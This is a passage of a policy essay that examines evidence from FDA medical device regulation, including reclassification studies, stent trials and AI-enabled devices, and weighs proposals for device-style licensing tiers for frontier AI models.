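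Wider use could explain this, because hospitals will send more reports about a device if more patients have it, even if each unit is as safe as before. Rogers could not adjust for use because too few of these device types appear in the claims data. In a rough cost-benefit calculation, Rogers weighs about one extra death a year per device type, valued at $10.8 million, against $32 million in new patents. The estimate of deaths is uncertain enough to include zero, and the value of the patents is doubtful too. In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, a response to an earlier draft, Fiedler asked whether the calculation properly accounts for the cost of the research behind the patents.

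For moves from Class II to I, Rogers finds that hospitalizations fell by 61% to 71% relative to what would otherwise have happened. The decline of 1.8 in the table reflects a much larger rise in reports for the comparison types than for the moved ones. It cannot be a drop from the level before the move, when reports averaged 0.14 a year.

Fiedler, an economist at the Brookings Institution, suggested one reason: the FDA's database began to include manufacturers' reports in 1996, just as many of these moves took place. Two device types could look equally safe in the sparse data from before 1996 and quite different once manufacturers' reports were included. Rogers replied that serious reports from other sources also fell, and that the device types that moved later had about half as many recalls as those they were compared with. The recall data start only in 2000, so they can't show how the groups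 compared before the moves, although the rates were similar in the first few years on record.

Regulators usually relax the rules for devices they already think are safe, which makes the comparison even harder. For the 1998 batch, the FDA looked for types with no reported deaths in previous years and well-understood characteristics. It also considered whether users could easily notice a change in the device or whether such a change was unlikely to add risk. Some of the moved types may therefore have been safer than comparison types with the same number of early reports. None of the devices in either analysis sustains life. Rogers accepts that the results apply to the lower-risk types within each class, and Fiedler doubts that the Class III results would hold for other Class III devices.

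Rogers also found that, among 25 device types moved from Class III to II, those in use longer had better safety results after the move. The estimated effect of the move was a higher share of serious reports for types in use less than about 30 years, and a lower share for older types. For moves from Class II to I, the turning point was about 63 years. With so few Class III types, the 30-year figure is only a rough guide, but the pattern makes sense because doctors and engineers have had time to learn how an old device fails. No frontier model has a record nearly that long. Evidence from contact lenses and hospital beds therefore gives little support for relaxing review of a model whose risks nobody understands well.

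### Can liability replace review?

Rogers attributes the apparent safety gains to companies becoming easier to sue. In the early 1990s, courts often treated 510(k) clearance as a defence against injury claims. The maker of a Class I device with no clearance lacked that defence, so it would have had a reason to spend more on safety as long as the spending saved more in expected damages than it cost. A small company has less reason to do so, because it can go bankrupt if the damages exceed its assets.

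Two tests seem to support this. Among publicly traded companies, the largest third had the biggest increase in patents that mention safety, while serious events fell less among small firms. Rogers also studied more than 200 device types that moved from Class II to Class I in 2015, most of which had already lost the legal defence. Their safety did not measurably change.

The timing is a problem for the liability theory. In 1996, *Medtronic v. Lohr* weakened the defence against lawsuits for Class II devices, so the devices reclassified in 1998 had less protection to lose. The makers of the Class II comparison devices also became easier to sue. Yet the larger fall in serious reports came five to seven years after reclassification, when the legal difference between the groups had already narrowed.

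Rogers's theory predicts the 2015 result, but so does the possibility that the earlier gains came from the change in the database, since no similar change happened in 2015. The design therefore gives only modest support to the liability explanation. The 2015 moves are better evidence that the FDA can stop reviewing some familiar, low-risk products before sale without a detectable increase in harm.

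Liability might deter a few rich AI developers more than it deters device start-ups, because injured people could collect larger damages from the rich developers. It would still be a weak deterrent against a catastrophe that cost more than the developer was worth. Rogers suggests compulsory insurance for small device firms, so that insurers have a reason to watch them. But insurers would find it harder to price the risk of a rare AI disaster than the risk of a faulty hospital bed.

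### The cost of going first

Even within one class, the first company may be at a disadvantage to those that follow. Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, examined three decades of PMA decisions and found that the first device of a new type spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in the approval process than the second. Earlier research on drugs had found a slight advantage for the first entrant. Stern estimated that the delay took up 16% to 21% of a pioneering device's expected time alone on the market and cost about 8% of its expected lifetime revenue.

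Once Stern accounted for whether a device had a new product code, the novelty of its technology explained none of the remaining variation in review time. Stern separated the two factors by looking at devices that the FDA had put under a new code although it already knew how they worked. For example, the agency approved the first implantable defibrillator in the 1980s, but later designs with new codes still went through review slowly.

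The delay seems to come largely from uncertainty about what an application should contain. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* reports that after the FDA published guidance for four device types, approval times for later applicants fell by 2.8 to 6.6 months. Four device types is a small sample, and the FDA may publish guidance at about the time reviewers would have become faster anyway, but the explanation fits the defibrillators well.

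A company can therefore benefit from waiting for a rival to go first, especially if it is short of money. *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2014), a conference version of the work, reports that the share of financially constrained firms was 25% to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers. This part of the finding depends on small firms. The delay itself could affect a large AI developer just as much, because it comes from a regulator that hasn't yet decided what evidence it wants. Publishing the required tests before the first application would help reduce the delay and spare the first developer the cost of working them out for everyone else.

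Bringing a device to market can take years of trials as well as FDA review. In *Characteristics of Pivotal Trials and FDA Review of Innovative Devices*, Rising and Moscovitch (2015) found that the main trials for 27 priority devices lasted a median of three years.

### How much testing is worth

In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2020) tried to find the best balance between testing and early access for coronary stents, small tubes that hold open a heart artery. Between 2004 and 2013, European rules required evidence that a stent was safe, while the FDA also required evidence that it was effective. European doctors could choose from 39 stents on average and American doctors from 11. Stents that reached both markets arrived in Europe ten months earlier. But just 20% of the stents sold only in Europe had a published trial, compared with 85% of those the FDA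 approved.

Some stents were on sale in Europe while their makers ran trials for the FDA. European doctors used these stents more, and more steadily, as the trials went on. Their use of stents without American trials showed neither change. Grennan and Town infer that doctors learned from the trials and valued what they learned.

They then built a model of the market. Each month of trial adds the same statistical precision, so uncertainty shrinks more slowly as the trial goes on. On their scale, uncertainty about a new stent's quality was 0.31 before any testing and 0.19 after the European tests. Another 12 months of trials would bring it to 0.14, and the next 12 only to 0.12. Every month also costs the company about $1.6 million and delays patients' access to the stent. The total benefit to patients and companies was greatest with trials 16 to 17 months longer than Europe required, close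 to what the FDA was asking for.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If new stents varied half as much in quality, or if trials were a fifth as informative, there would be little or no case for more testing than Europe required. If trials cost twice as much and some companies gave up as a result, the best extra trial length would fall to between seven and nine months. The study also can't show what would happen without basic safety rules, because both markets had them. Europe has since tightened its rules. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a 2026 review, cites an industry survey in which devices took a median of 19 to 22 months from application to certificate, though the respondents were self-selected.

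The logic of Grennan and Town's model doesn't depend on the number of firms, so it applies to a market of a few large developers better than Rogers's results on entry do. By that logic, great uncertainty about a frontier AI model favours more testing before release, but if the tests reveal little about how the AI will behave in use, extra months of testing mostly delay the release. The stent figures don't transfer to AI. Grennan and Town measured benefits through the choices of specialist doctors acting for their patients, and a similar study of AI would miss harm to people who never chose to use it.

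Monitoring after sale could reduce the need for long trials. Grennan and Town found that European doctors learned almost nothing from everyday use, because nobody systematically linked each stent to its patient's results. If monitoring data were as informative as a trial and cost nothing extra to collect, the best policy would require no trials beyond the European ones, and the total benefit would rise by up to 18%. AI developers that run models on their own servers can collect data on use much faster than hospitals can follow stent patients. This makes early release with close monitoring more attractive for harms that start small, but it offers little protection when the first failure could be catastrophic.

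## How the FDA handles AI products as medical devices

The FDA has applied its device classes to AI for years, mostly to narrow products. One program marks suspicious spots on a mammogram, and another moves a scan with a possible brain bleed to the top of the radiologist's list. These products can show how the classes work for software that learns from data and changes often, but not how they would work for a general-purpose model.

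By September 2026 the FDA had authorized about 1,600 AI-enabled devices (Mesko 2026, *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*). *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (Kim 2026, Berkeley Technology Law Journal) gives a lower count of over 1,200 and reports that 96% of them came through 510(k) clearance. Yearly authorizations rose from 18 in 2016 to 235 in 2024. In 2025 the FDA cleared at least 255 AI devices for radiology alone (Carey, *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*). These totals are approximate because the FDA identifies AI devices mainly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms.

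About 98% of all devices that need review before sale take the same route as 96% of AI products, though critics often cite the 96% as a sign of special leniency. Most AI products are in Class II, and so far the FDA has handled them much as it handles catheters and thermometers.

### Predicates, trials and recalls

Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023), in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices and their 510(k) predicate networks*, traced the predicates of AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third descended directly from a device without AI. In radiology, the AI's task often changed along the chain of predicates. The chain of invented breathing alarms had the same weakness. But the researchers found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI components.

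Published evidence from patients is limited. *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) found no published clinical validation for 226 of 521 authorized AI devices (43%), and randomized trials for only 22. Some of the 226 may still have been tested, because companies also give the FDA data that they never publish. For a program that flags bleeds, a test on stored scans with known diagnoses gives good evidence of accuracy, but less evidence of whether patients do better once a hospital starts using the program.

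*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) counted 182 recalls among 950 AI devices. The recalls involved only 60 devices (6.3%), and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization. The most common cause was diagnostic or measurement errors. Everhart and colleagues found a higher rate, 11.4%, for cleared devices in general, but many of the AI devices had been on sale for only a year or two.

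A software recall may be only an update that the company sends out before anyone gets hurt. Harm that never leads to a recall is probably more worrying. If a program misses a small tumour and the radiologist misses it too, the patient may learn of the cancer a year later, and nobody will think to report the software. A low recall rate is therefore weak evidence that AI devices are safe.

### Changes the FDA authorizes in advance

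Developers like to retrain their models as new data come in, which could require a new FDA submission each time. In 2019 the FDA proposed predetermined change control plans to avoid these repeat submissions, and Congress authorized them in 2022. The maker describes future changes in its original submission, and if the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make them without submitting again. The agency published final guidance on such plans for AI devices in August 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service.

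Take the invented ceiling camera that watches hospital patients for pauses in breathing. A plan for it might work like this:

1. The company lists the changes it expects to make, such as retraining the algorithm on more recordings from the same type of camera.
2. It specifies how it will test each change and what result it must reach. A retrained algorithm might have to catch at least 93 of 100 pauses in a fixed set of recordings, with no more false alarms than before.
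3. FDA staff review the plan together with the camera, and the clearance covers both.
4. When the company retrains the algorithm, it runs the tests. If the new version passes, the company releases it, tells users what has changed and keeps the records for inspectors.
5. If the new version fails, or the change is not in the plan, the company can't use the plan to release it.

Suppose the company adds recordings of patients under heavy blankets, and the new version catches 95 of 100 pauses. The plan covers that update. It would not cover retraining the algorithm to watch infants at home, however well the new version scored. In a clearance letter, the FDA states the legal rule that a change consistent with the plan needs no new notification, but a major change of intended use does.

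In December 2025, the FDA cleared UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes follow an insulin schedule set by their clinician, along with a plan for later updates. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the company may add languages such as Spanish and Mandarin, connect new glucose monitors, add newly approved insulins and raise the maximum dose that a clinician can set. Every update must pass all of the automated tests, and readings imported from a new source must match manually entered ones exactly. The dosing logic must also stay deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same dose. The plan would not cover a version of UpDoc in which a language model chose the dose.

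These limits work because insulin dosing by a fixed rule has a right answer that a computer can check. The company has to name the changes and the tests beforehand, so a plan is harder to write for a product whose next version may have abilities nobody predicted. The plans are also too new for recall data to show whether changes made under them cause more or fewer problems than changes the FDA reviews one at a time.

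### Harrison.ai and the trusted developer

In October 2025 Harrison.ai, which makes software for reading X-rays and CT scans, petitioned the FDA for more freedom than a change control plan allows. Under its proposal, a maker that already held a clearance could sell later products of similar types without a new 510(k). The petition covered four types of radiology software that detect, diagnose or triage. According to Carey's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, a clearance for triage software would count only towards more triage software, while a clearance for any of the other three types would count towards all three of those types. The maker would also have to monitor its products after sale, meet transparency requirements and train users, and the special controls would still apply.

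Harrison.ai made its case again in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, a reply to the FDA's decision. Radiologists in Sydney or London can use a tool that checks a chest X-ray for more than a hundred findings, while the company's nine American clearances cover 13 indications. The United States may be short of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033, yet AI assists with only about 1% of its diagnostic radiology tasks. An X-ray taken at night in a rural hospital may wait a long time to be read. A broad tool could detect a lung cancer that nobody was looking for.

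The FDA refused on April 1, 2026, mainly because a clearance is a judgement about one product. According to Carey, the agency wrote that holding a clearance "may not reflect that a manufacturer is proficient" in the methods behind even that device, let alone the next one. Software that finds a lump and software that estimates whether the lump is cancer need different tests, and a company can be good at one and bad at the other. The FDA also objected that manufacturers would judge their own risks and design their own monitoring, and that it would have no way to evaluate each plan.

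In its petition, Harrison.ai assumed that radiologists would readily notice when the software went wrong. The FDA's answer seems right, because after a screening mammogram a doctor often can't tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy. Users also can't easily tell when a diagnostic program has become slightly worse, whereas they can spot a broken thermometer by taking another reading.

Most of the more than 45 comments opposed the petition. The American College of Radiology warned that companies less experienced with FDA rules might misjudge whether a product was exempt, according to Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*.

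Over several years, the FDA put every 510(k) submission for one type of detection or diagnosis software on hold, each time partly because of problems with performance testing. Many of the companies already had a similar product on the market. The FDA took this as proof that experience doesn't guarantee good work. Harrison.ai replied that if even experienced companies always have their submissions put on hold, the FDA's expectations may be the problem.

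A hold rate of 100% can't settle this, because the rate would be the same whether all the submissions were poor or companies couldn't tell what the reviewers wanted. It would help more to know whether experienced companies had fewer or less serious problems than newcomers. If they did, a developer's record would be useful to a regulator.

In 2017 the FDA began the Software Precertification pilot with nine companies to test whether developers with excellent software practices could face lighter review of their products. In its 2022 report on the pilot, the agency concluded that this approach would require a change in the law.

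A good track record is evidence that a company keeps proper documentation, reports faults promptly and doesn't hide bad test results. That could justify fewer inspections or a broader change control plan. But a track record is much weaker evidence that the company's next product works, especially if the product does something new. This distinction matters a lot for frontier models. There are few developers, so a regulator could get to know them well, but the abilities that cause the most concern may be ones that no earlier model had.

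### The 2026 paper on generative AI

On August 18, 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how to handle medical devices built on generative models, which produce text, images or other content. A program that flags brain bleeds takes one kind of input and gives one kind of answer, while a generative model may take almost any question and answer it differently each time. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a discussion paper, not draft guidance, and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers.

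The FDA would first place each function of a device on a grid, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). One axis is how independently the device acts, from giving information to taking action. The other is how badly a wrong output could hurt someone. Software that explains a cholesterol result would be near the bottom, and software that orders a drug without asking a doctor near the top. Functions for patients may count as riskier than functions for clinicians, since patients are less likely to recognize a mistake. Neither axis measures how well anyone understands the safeguards, which is half of the statutory test for Class III.

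**Testing competence.** FDA reviewers usually rely on tests with a representative sample of inputs. In the paper, the agency concedes that generative devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs for this to be practical (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). It suggests an approach modelled on how the medical profession examines doctors. The maker would first benchmark the device's clinical knowledge, analysis, safety behaviour and communication, and check that it performs well across different patient groups. The maker would then confirm the results in real or realistic clinical conditions, though not always with a new clinical study. The tests would cover the finished device, not just the *foundation model* (the general-purpose model underneath).

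An exam works for doctors partly because someone who passes usually has many abilities the exam doesn't test, such as noticing that a patient is getting worse. Passing is weaker evidence of those abilities in an AI model, which can answer hard questions and then fail at something easy. So the clinical confirmation probably matters more than the benchmarks, and the FDA has not yet said how much of it a maker would need.

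The FDA also hasn't settled how well a device must perform. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* reports that the agency might compare a device with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or with the median clinician in practice. Suppose the panel identifies 100 urgent cases and the median clinician catches 80 of them. A device that catches 82 would pass by the second standard but miss 18 of the panel's cases. Even a device that catches 75 might be an improvement for patients who would otherwise see no doctor.

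After release, the maker could monitor a device by repeating the original benchmarks at intervals, having independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, or watching for declining performance. The FDA also asks whether other AI systems could do some of this supervision. In return for better monitoring, the agency might accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks. Congress already allows a similar trade for devices with premarket approval, though how well it works depends on the quality of the monitoring.

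Many device makers build on a foundation model that belongs to another company. If that company changes the model, a medical device can start behaving differently even though its maker changed nothing. The FDA raises this in a separate question. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, a device maker could rerun the original benchmarks after each update, perhaps under a change control plan. That would only help if the maker knew about the update, so it would need a contract that requires notice or lets it stay on the old version.

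Device makers that use someone else's model may also be unable to answer basic questions about it. The FDA's digital health advisory committee wanted companies to report measures such as error and hallucination rates, but recognized that this could be difficult for those using an outside model. The agency therefore suggests that foundation model developers could send it information in confidence, for reviewers to consult when a device maker applies. A lawyer interviewed by MedTech Dive compared this to the arrangement for drug capsules, whose manufacturer can tell the FDA how it makes them without telling the drug company.

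The file would be voluntary and would not count as authorization of the model. Each device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective. A frontier developer could decline to take part and still sell its model to device makers, although the FDA might then review those makers' products more slowly. The FDA would learn more about general-purpose models without regulating them.

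### Since the comments closed

The comment period ended on October 19, 2026. The FDA received more than 500 comments with a wide range of advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two-axis grid but warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access and discourage investment. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want the companies that make generative devices to be responsible for their safety and performance, arguing that these companies are best able to evaluate them.

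*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the FDA still plans to develop a policy, but the agency appears not to have published a draft by early December.

Whether the FDA has authorized a generative AI device depends on whether UpDoc's software counts as one. On June 25, 2026, UpDoc announced the first clearance of medical software that uses large language models to communicate with patients, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). Yet in September a health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not authorized any generative AI-enabled device.

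The public record of the December 2025 clearance helps explain the contradiction. The FDA compared UpDoc with an earlier insulin dose calculator and put it under a regulation for lung-function calculators. The decision summary describes a conversation service and a separate clinical service, and doesn't mention a language model. In *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), Innolitics infers that a language model talks to the patient and collects the facts, while ordinary code calculates the dose from the clinician's instructions. Innolitics wasn't certain at the time that the June announcement concerned the same clearance. If it did, the FDA seems to have treated the product as a dose calculator with a conversational front end.

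The FDA asked for tests of whether patients and clinicians could use UpDoc safely, but the summary lists no clinical studies. An earlier randomized trial at Stanford tested voice-based AI for managing insulin. Fixed code removes the risk that the language model will invent a dose, but the model could still get a spoken blood glucose reading wrong and pass the incorrect number to the calculator.

At least one generative product is on the market with the FDA's knowledge but without its authorization. The product, Unpacked, is made by Limbic, which provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. According to Innolitics, Unpacked is part of a pilot called TEMPO, which lets companies collect data from real use before they apply for authorization. The FDA has also granted several generative tools "breakthrough" status, which gives a company closer contact with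 reviewers but does not allow it to sell the product.

### Too weak for AI, or too strict?

Kim argues that AI should never have come under device law. In the late 1980s the FDA decided to treat some medical software as a device, although a critic, Vincent Brannigan, had told Congress in 1986 that FDA staff saw software as "some kind of new bedpan." Kim thinks the agency repeated the mistake with AI. A learned statistical model is neither a physical object nor an ordinary set of instructions, so comparing one with an older product makes little sense. Kim suggests regulating medical AI as a drug or creating a new FDA centre for it.

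The argument about definitions is not very persuasive on its own. Whether the FDA's tests can reveal how a program fails matters more than what kind of thing the program is. The drug comparison has some merit here, since drug reviewers often rely on trials of products whose workings nobody fully understands. But unlike a drug, an AI product may change after approval.

Kim's argument about what happens after sale is stronger. The FDA has been relying less on testing before sale and more on surveillance afterwards, and its record on surveillance is poor. Late and missing injury reports for other devices support this, and harm from a diagnostic program is harder to notice than harm from a broken hip. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors don't always keep their AI tools working well. Congress has asked the FDA to report whether it needs new legal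 powers to monitor AI devices in use. When the agency asked for views on how to measure real-world performance, patients called for stronger reporting and device companies opposed new requirements, according to Healthcare Dive.

The FDA also does not regulate general-purpose chatbots as devices, because their developers don't sell them for a medical purpose. Yet people ask these chatbots about their symptoms and mental health. In a study cited by MedTech Dive, nearly a quarter of people who used language models reported using one for mental health. A company that builds a careful therapy program and describes it honestly may face FDA review, while a chatbot that does much the same thing without the label does not. One lawyer said that nobody wants to be "the guinea pig," and some makers respond by building administrative tools that fall just outside device regulation.

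Most of the evidence that the rules keep useful tools from patients comes from companies that want to sell those tools. Harrison.ai's figure of 1% measures how much American radiologists use AI, not how many patients suffer because radiologists don't use it more. Price, insurance payment and hospitals' caution could also keep use low. The company reports that its products have reached 6.7 million patients worldwide, but that figure doesn't show how many of them benefited.

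Harrison.ai objects to the studies the FDA often wants, in which several radiologists read many scans with and without the software. These studies are expensive, and the company would prefer to measure only the software's own accuracy, arguing that doctors routinely check its suggestions. But doctors may trust the software too much, and an accuracy test can't detect that. Harrison.ai also wants the FDA to accept more data from hospitals abroad, which is easier to support, provided the patients and equipment are similar to those in the US.

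The company also points out a drawback of FDA review that official statistics omit. The FDA tracks rejected and withdrawn applications, but it doesn't systematically record when a maker removes findings from its product to get through review. If a tool can detect 100 conditions abroad and 13 in the United States, American patients might be missing early diagnoses of the other 87, or they might be better off without unproven functions. Researchers could help settle this by comparing hospitals that use the broad tool with similar ones that don't, counting both cancers found early and unnecessary biopsies.

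## Proposals to sort AI into device-style tiers

The FDA can sort medical AI products by what they are for. People who want FDA-style oversight of AI in general have to sort systems by something else, such as how hard they are to explain, how much computation went into them or how much harm they could do. They also disagree about what the top tier should require, and about whether a company should have to show that its model is safe or the government should have to show that it isn't.

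### Tutt's five types

Andrew Tutt, a Justice Department lawyer writing in a personal capacity, made an early proposal in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). He wanted a federal agency to approve certain complex and dangerous algorithms before anyone could sell them. He compared algorithms with drugs more than with devices. Even a drug's maker can't easily predict what it will do in the body. Pfizer, for example, was developing Viagra for heart disease when it found a different use for it. Machine learning has the same problem. When IBM's Watson answered "Toronto" to a quiz question about US cities, its engineers could only guess why.

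Tutt suggested sorting algorithms by how predictable, explainable and intelligent they are. The examples in the table are not Tutt's.

| Type | Description | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, "white box" | Follows fixed instructions | A payroll program |
| 1, "grey box" | Not fully determined in advance, but easy to predict and explain | A simple sales forecast with some randomness |
| 2, "black box" | Difficult or impossible to predict or explain | A film recommender that learns from viewers |
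| 3, "sentient" | Can pass a Turing test, by seeming human in conversation | A convincing chatbot |
| 4, "singularity" | Can improve itself recursively | A model that designs its own better successors |

Frontier models would fall into the upper types. Nobody can fully predict or explain what they do, so all are at least Type 2. Many can pass for a person in conversation, which makes them Type 3, although a Turing test is poor evidence of sentience. Tutt thought Type 4 was probably a long way off. But in October 2026 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people were already using AI in many ways to improve AI, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制*, 2026). Whether that counts as Type 4 depends on how much human help the definition allows. A chatbot from a few years ago and today's most capable model could both be in Type 3, even if only one could help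 someone attack a power grid.

The scale also ranks some harmless software too high. Tutt wrote that a program that predicts which films people will like isn't necessarily dangerous if it fails, yet it would be Type 2 if nobody could explain its choices. Tutt wanted to regulate only the most "opaque, complex, and dangerous" types, but the scale doesn't measure danger. Class III requires both limited knowledge of a device and high stakes, while Tutt's types reflect only how limited the knowledge is.

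Tutt's performance standards have aged better. A self-driving car, for instance, would need to have fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, with 95% statistical confidence. This is like a special control that sets a fixed level of performance for a Class II device. The standard is very demanding, since even a car with no fatal accidents would have to drive about 265 million miles to meet it. Road deaths are common enough for the agency to calculate a starting figure, but it would have no such data for an AI catastrophe that has never happened.

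Under Tutt's proposal, the agency could also approve an algorithm for limited uses, such as cruise control only on highways, and punish companies that marketed it for others. To be approved, an algorithm would have to be safe and effective for its intended use, with adequate measures against misuse. This test works for a car, but a frontier developer would first have to specify its model's intended use.

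### Foundation models as Class III devices

For *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed 20 experts and reviewed the literature to see whether FDA-style oversight could work for foundation models. It found that these models are at least as complex as Class III devices and more novel, and that their risks are potentially just as severe. Because the models are used across the economy, it expected some of these risks to go well beyond those of any device.

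The institute found that nobody knows how well the available safeguards work, and that methods for estimating the risks are poor or don't exist. This is close to the "insufficient information" that keeps a high-stakes device in Class III. It is more relevant than complexity, which isn't part of the legal test for that class.

The institute recommended checks at several points in the supply chain:

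- Developers would notify regulators before large training runs and share information about them.
- A foundation model would need approval before it went on the market, with audits by third parties.
- Some high-risk applications built on the model would need a further approval, and existing agencies for each sector would review particular uses.
- After release, developers and hosting companies would have to restrict or withdraw a model that proved harmful.

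At the approval gates, the developer would bear the burden of proof.

The institute's account of the FDA fits the most demanding cases but is too favorable to the rest of the system. The institute is right that novel devices get more scrutiny, since an unprecedented device starts in Class III, and that the FDA must agree before a company tests a risky device on patients. But it also says developers must do rigorous testing under a protocol agreed with the agency. Most devices that need review go through 510(k) instead, usually without clinical data, and the FDA did not require a trial in patients even for the Sprint Fidelis lead, a Class III device. The institute also praises the central registry of incident reports, though manufacturers file many of those reports late. A reader who took the paper's description as typical would expect a copied system to provide more protection than the FDA's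 does.

The institute acknowledged other limits. Compliance is expensive, which could leave the market to a few large companies, so the institute suggested lighter requirements for small companies with few users. The FDA mostly judges products in narrow contexts and may be poorly equipped to find unexpected abilities. A regulator may also depend on the industry for expertise, and the institute wanted independent experts in universities and government to offset that dependence.

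Paying for the regulator is probably the easier part. The institute used Britain's Civil Aviation Authority as a benchmark, with revenue of £140 million and more than 1,000 staff. If five frontier developers split that amount equally, each would pay £28 million a year, which is small compared with the cost of training their models. But an agency funded by five companies could find it hard to stand up to any of them, so fixed fees set by law would be safer than negotiated ones.

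Most of these proposals say little about the lower tiers, which would cover ordinary AI. Tutt would leave the vast majority of algorithms alone, whereas the FDA requires even toothbrush companies to register. In March 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications policy, suggested notification for limited-risk AI but also mentioned the burden this would impose.

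The size of that burden depends on what "notification" means. In device law, it includes a 510(k), which often requires extensive testing. A form with the developer's name, the product and a contact address would take very little work, and it seems enough for a bottom tier that works like device registration.

### What a top tier would contain

*Certified Safe* (August 2024) proposes an approval scheme for only the largest AI projects, modeled mainly on aircraft certification. In the United States, an aircraft company and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agree early on which rules a new design must meet and how the company will show that it meets them. The company then does the analysis and testing, and the FAA certifies the design if satisfied.

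The AI version would require approval at two main points, before a developer starts a very large training run and again before it deploys the finished model. In between, the developer and the regulator would agree on a plan for testing the model. A "deployment card" would document the deployment, and monitoring would continue after release.

Device law has no requirement as early as the training authorization. A pacemaker company can design and build a prototype without permission because the prototype can't hurt patients until it is used on them. A trained model may be dangerous before it goes on sale, since somebody could steal it or the developer could use it internally without adequate controls. Requiring authorization earlier therefore makes sense, but the regulator would have to decide without seeing the model. It could do little more than check the company's security and its plans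 for testing, and guess at the model's capability from the amount of computation.

The test plan is the part most worth copying. Agreeing on the tests beforehand would shorten the kind of delay that Stern found for the first device of a new type. It would also make it harder for a developer to run many tests and submit only the favorable results.

*Certified Safe* concedes five difficulties:

- Developers might deploy models without permission.
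- The regulator has to specify what makes a model ready to deploy.
- Experiments on models have to be reliable.
- The scheme needs a way to filter out safe models before they enter the process.
- It has to keep the regulatory overhead low.

Deciding what counts as ready looks like the hardest part. An aircraft regulator can require a wing to bear one and a half times the greatest load expected in service, because engineers know what loads a wing meets and how it breaks. No one has a similar figure for a model that might deceive its users or help a terrorist. Without one, an agreed plan could specify every test and still leave the regulator to decide by instinct whether the results were good enough.

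Aircraft certification has failed in a similar way. The FAA certified the 737 MAX as a change to a 1960s design, and Boeing employees did much of the checking on the agency's behalf. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software that many FAA staff didn't fully understand pushed the nose down. Aviation remains extremely safe overall, but an AI scheme modelled on it would need rules about how far a new model can rely on an old approval, and reviewers who can check the developer's work themselves.

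### Applications or base models

The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, has argued that FDA methods fit AI applications better than the base models they are built on. The FDA's procedures give this view considerable support, because the agency weighs a device's benefits against its risks for particular patients and a particular use. A company can show that a program finds brain bleeds, but it can't show that a general-purpose model is "effective" without specifying a use. The FDA's 2026 paper on generative AI also focuses on the finished device.

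The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted gates for both base models and the applications built on them. It regarded the release of the base model as the most obvious point at which risks can spread, because one fault could affect every application that uses the model. Tutt made a related argument for a single agency. The same algorithm might one day drive a car and fly an aeroplane, and two separate regulators could reach different conclusions about it and never share what they had learned.

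Separating the kinds of harm resolves much of this dispute. Suppose a bank uses a frontier model to screen loan applications and it turns down too many good borrowers. The result depends on the bank's instructions, its data and whether its staff check the decisions. A banking regulator can examine all of that, while a test of the base model would reveal little. Now suppose the same model can give expert help with making a biological weapon. A user can ask for that help directly, without a company building an application first. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can run a copy, even after the developer withdraws the original. Rules for applications can't deal with this, so oversight for severe misuse and loss of control has to cover the base model.

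The FDA considers a device's benefits as well as its risks, but a regulator that checked base models only for dangerous capabilities would have no way to do the same. It would get the blame for disasters but little credit for useful models released on time, so it could easily become too cautious.

### The case against licensing

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, opposes licensing for AI. Critics of licensing generally argue that it slows useful work and protects the companies that can best afford the paperwork, when existing laws could deal with harms as they arise. Tutt discussed a related criticism, that federal agencies pursue their narrow missions without regard to side effects, choose their priorities according to the news, and treat similar risks differently. He replied that a properly structured agency could avoid these faults. That's true, but it isn't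 very reassuring, because agencies are usually meant to be properly structured and can still have these faults.

The argument that strict rules reduce competition is weaker for frontier models than for most products. Rogers found that lighter rules brought in many new device companies, but a company that can train a frontier model can afford a costly review. Licensing would do much more damage if the threshold covered start-ups, universities or people adapting free models, and a fixed threshold will cover more of them as computation gets cheaper.

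Tutt's argument against relying on existing law is the stronger one. Courts have a workable idea of what makes a person negligent, but not of what negligence would mean for an algorithm. Lawyers may also struggle to divide responsibility among the company that wrote the code, the one that sold the training data and the customer who changed both. These problems would probably make lawsuits a slow remedy, and developers also have a limited ability to pay for a catastrophe.

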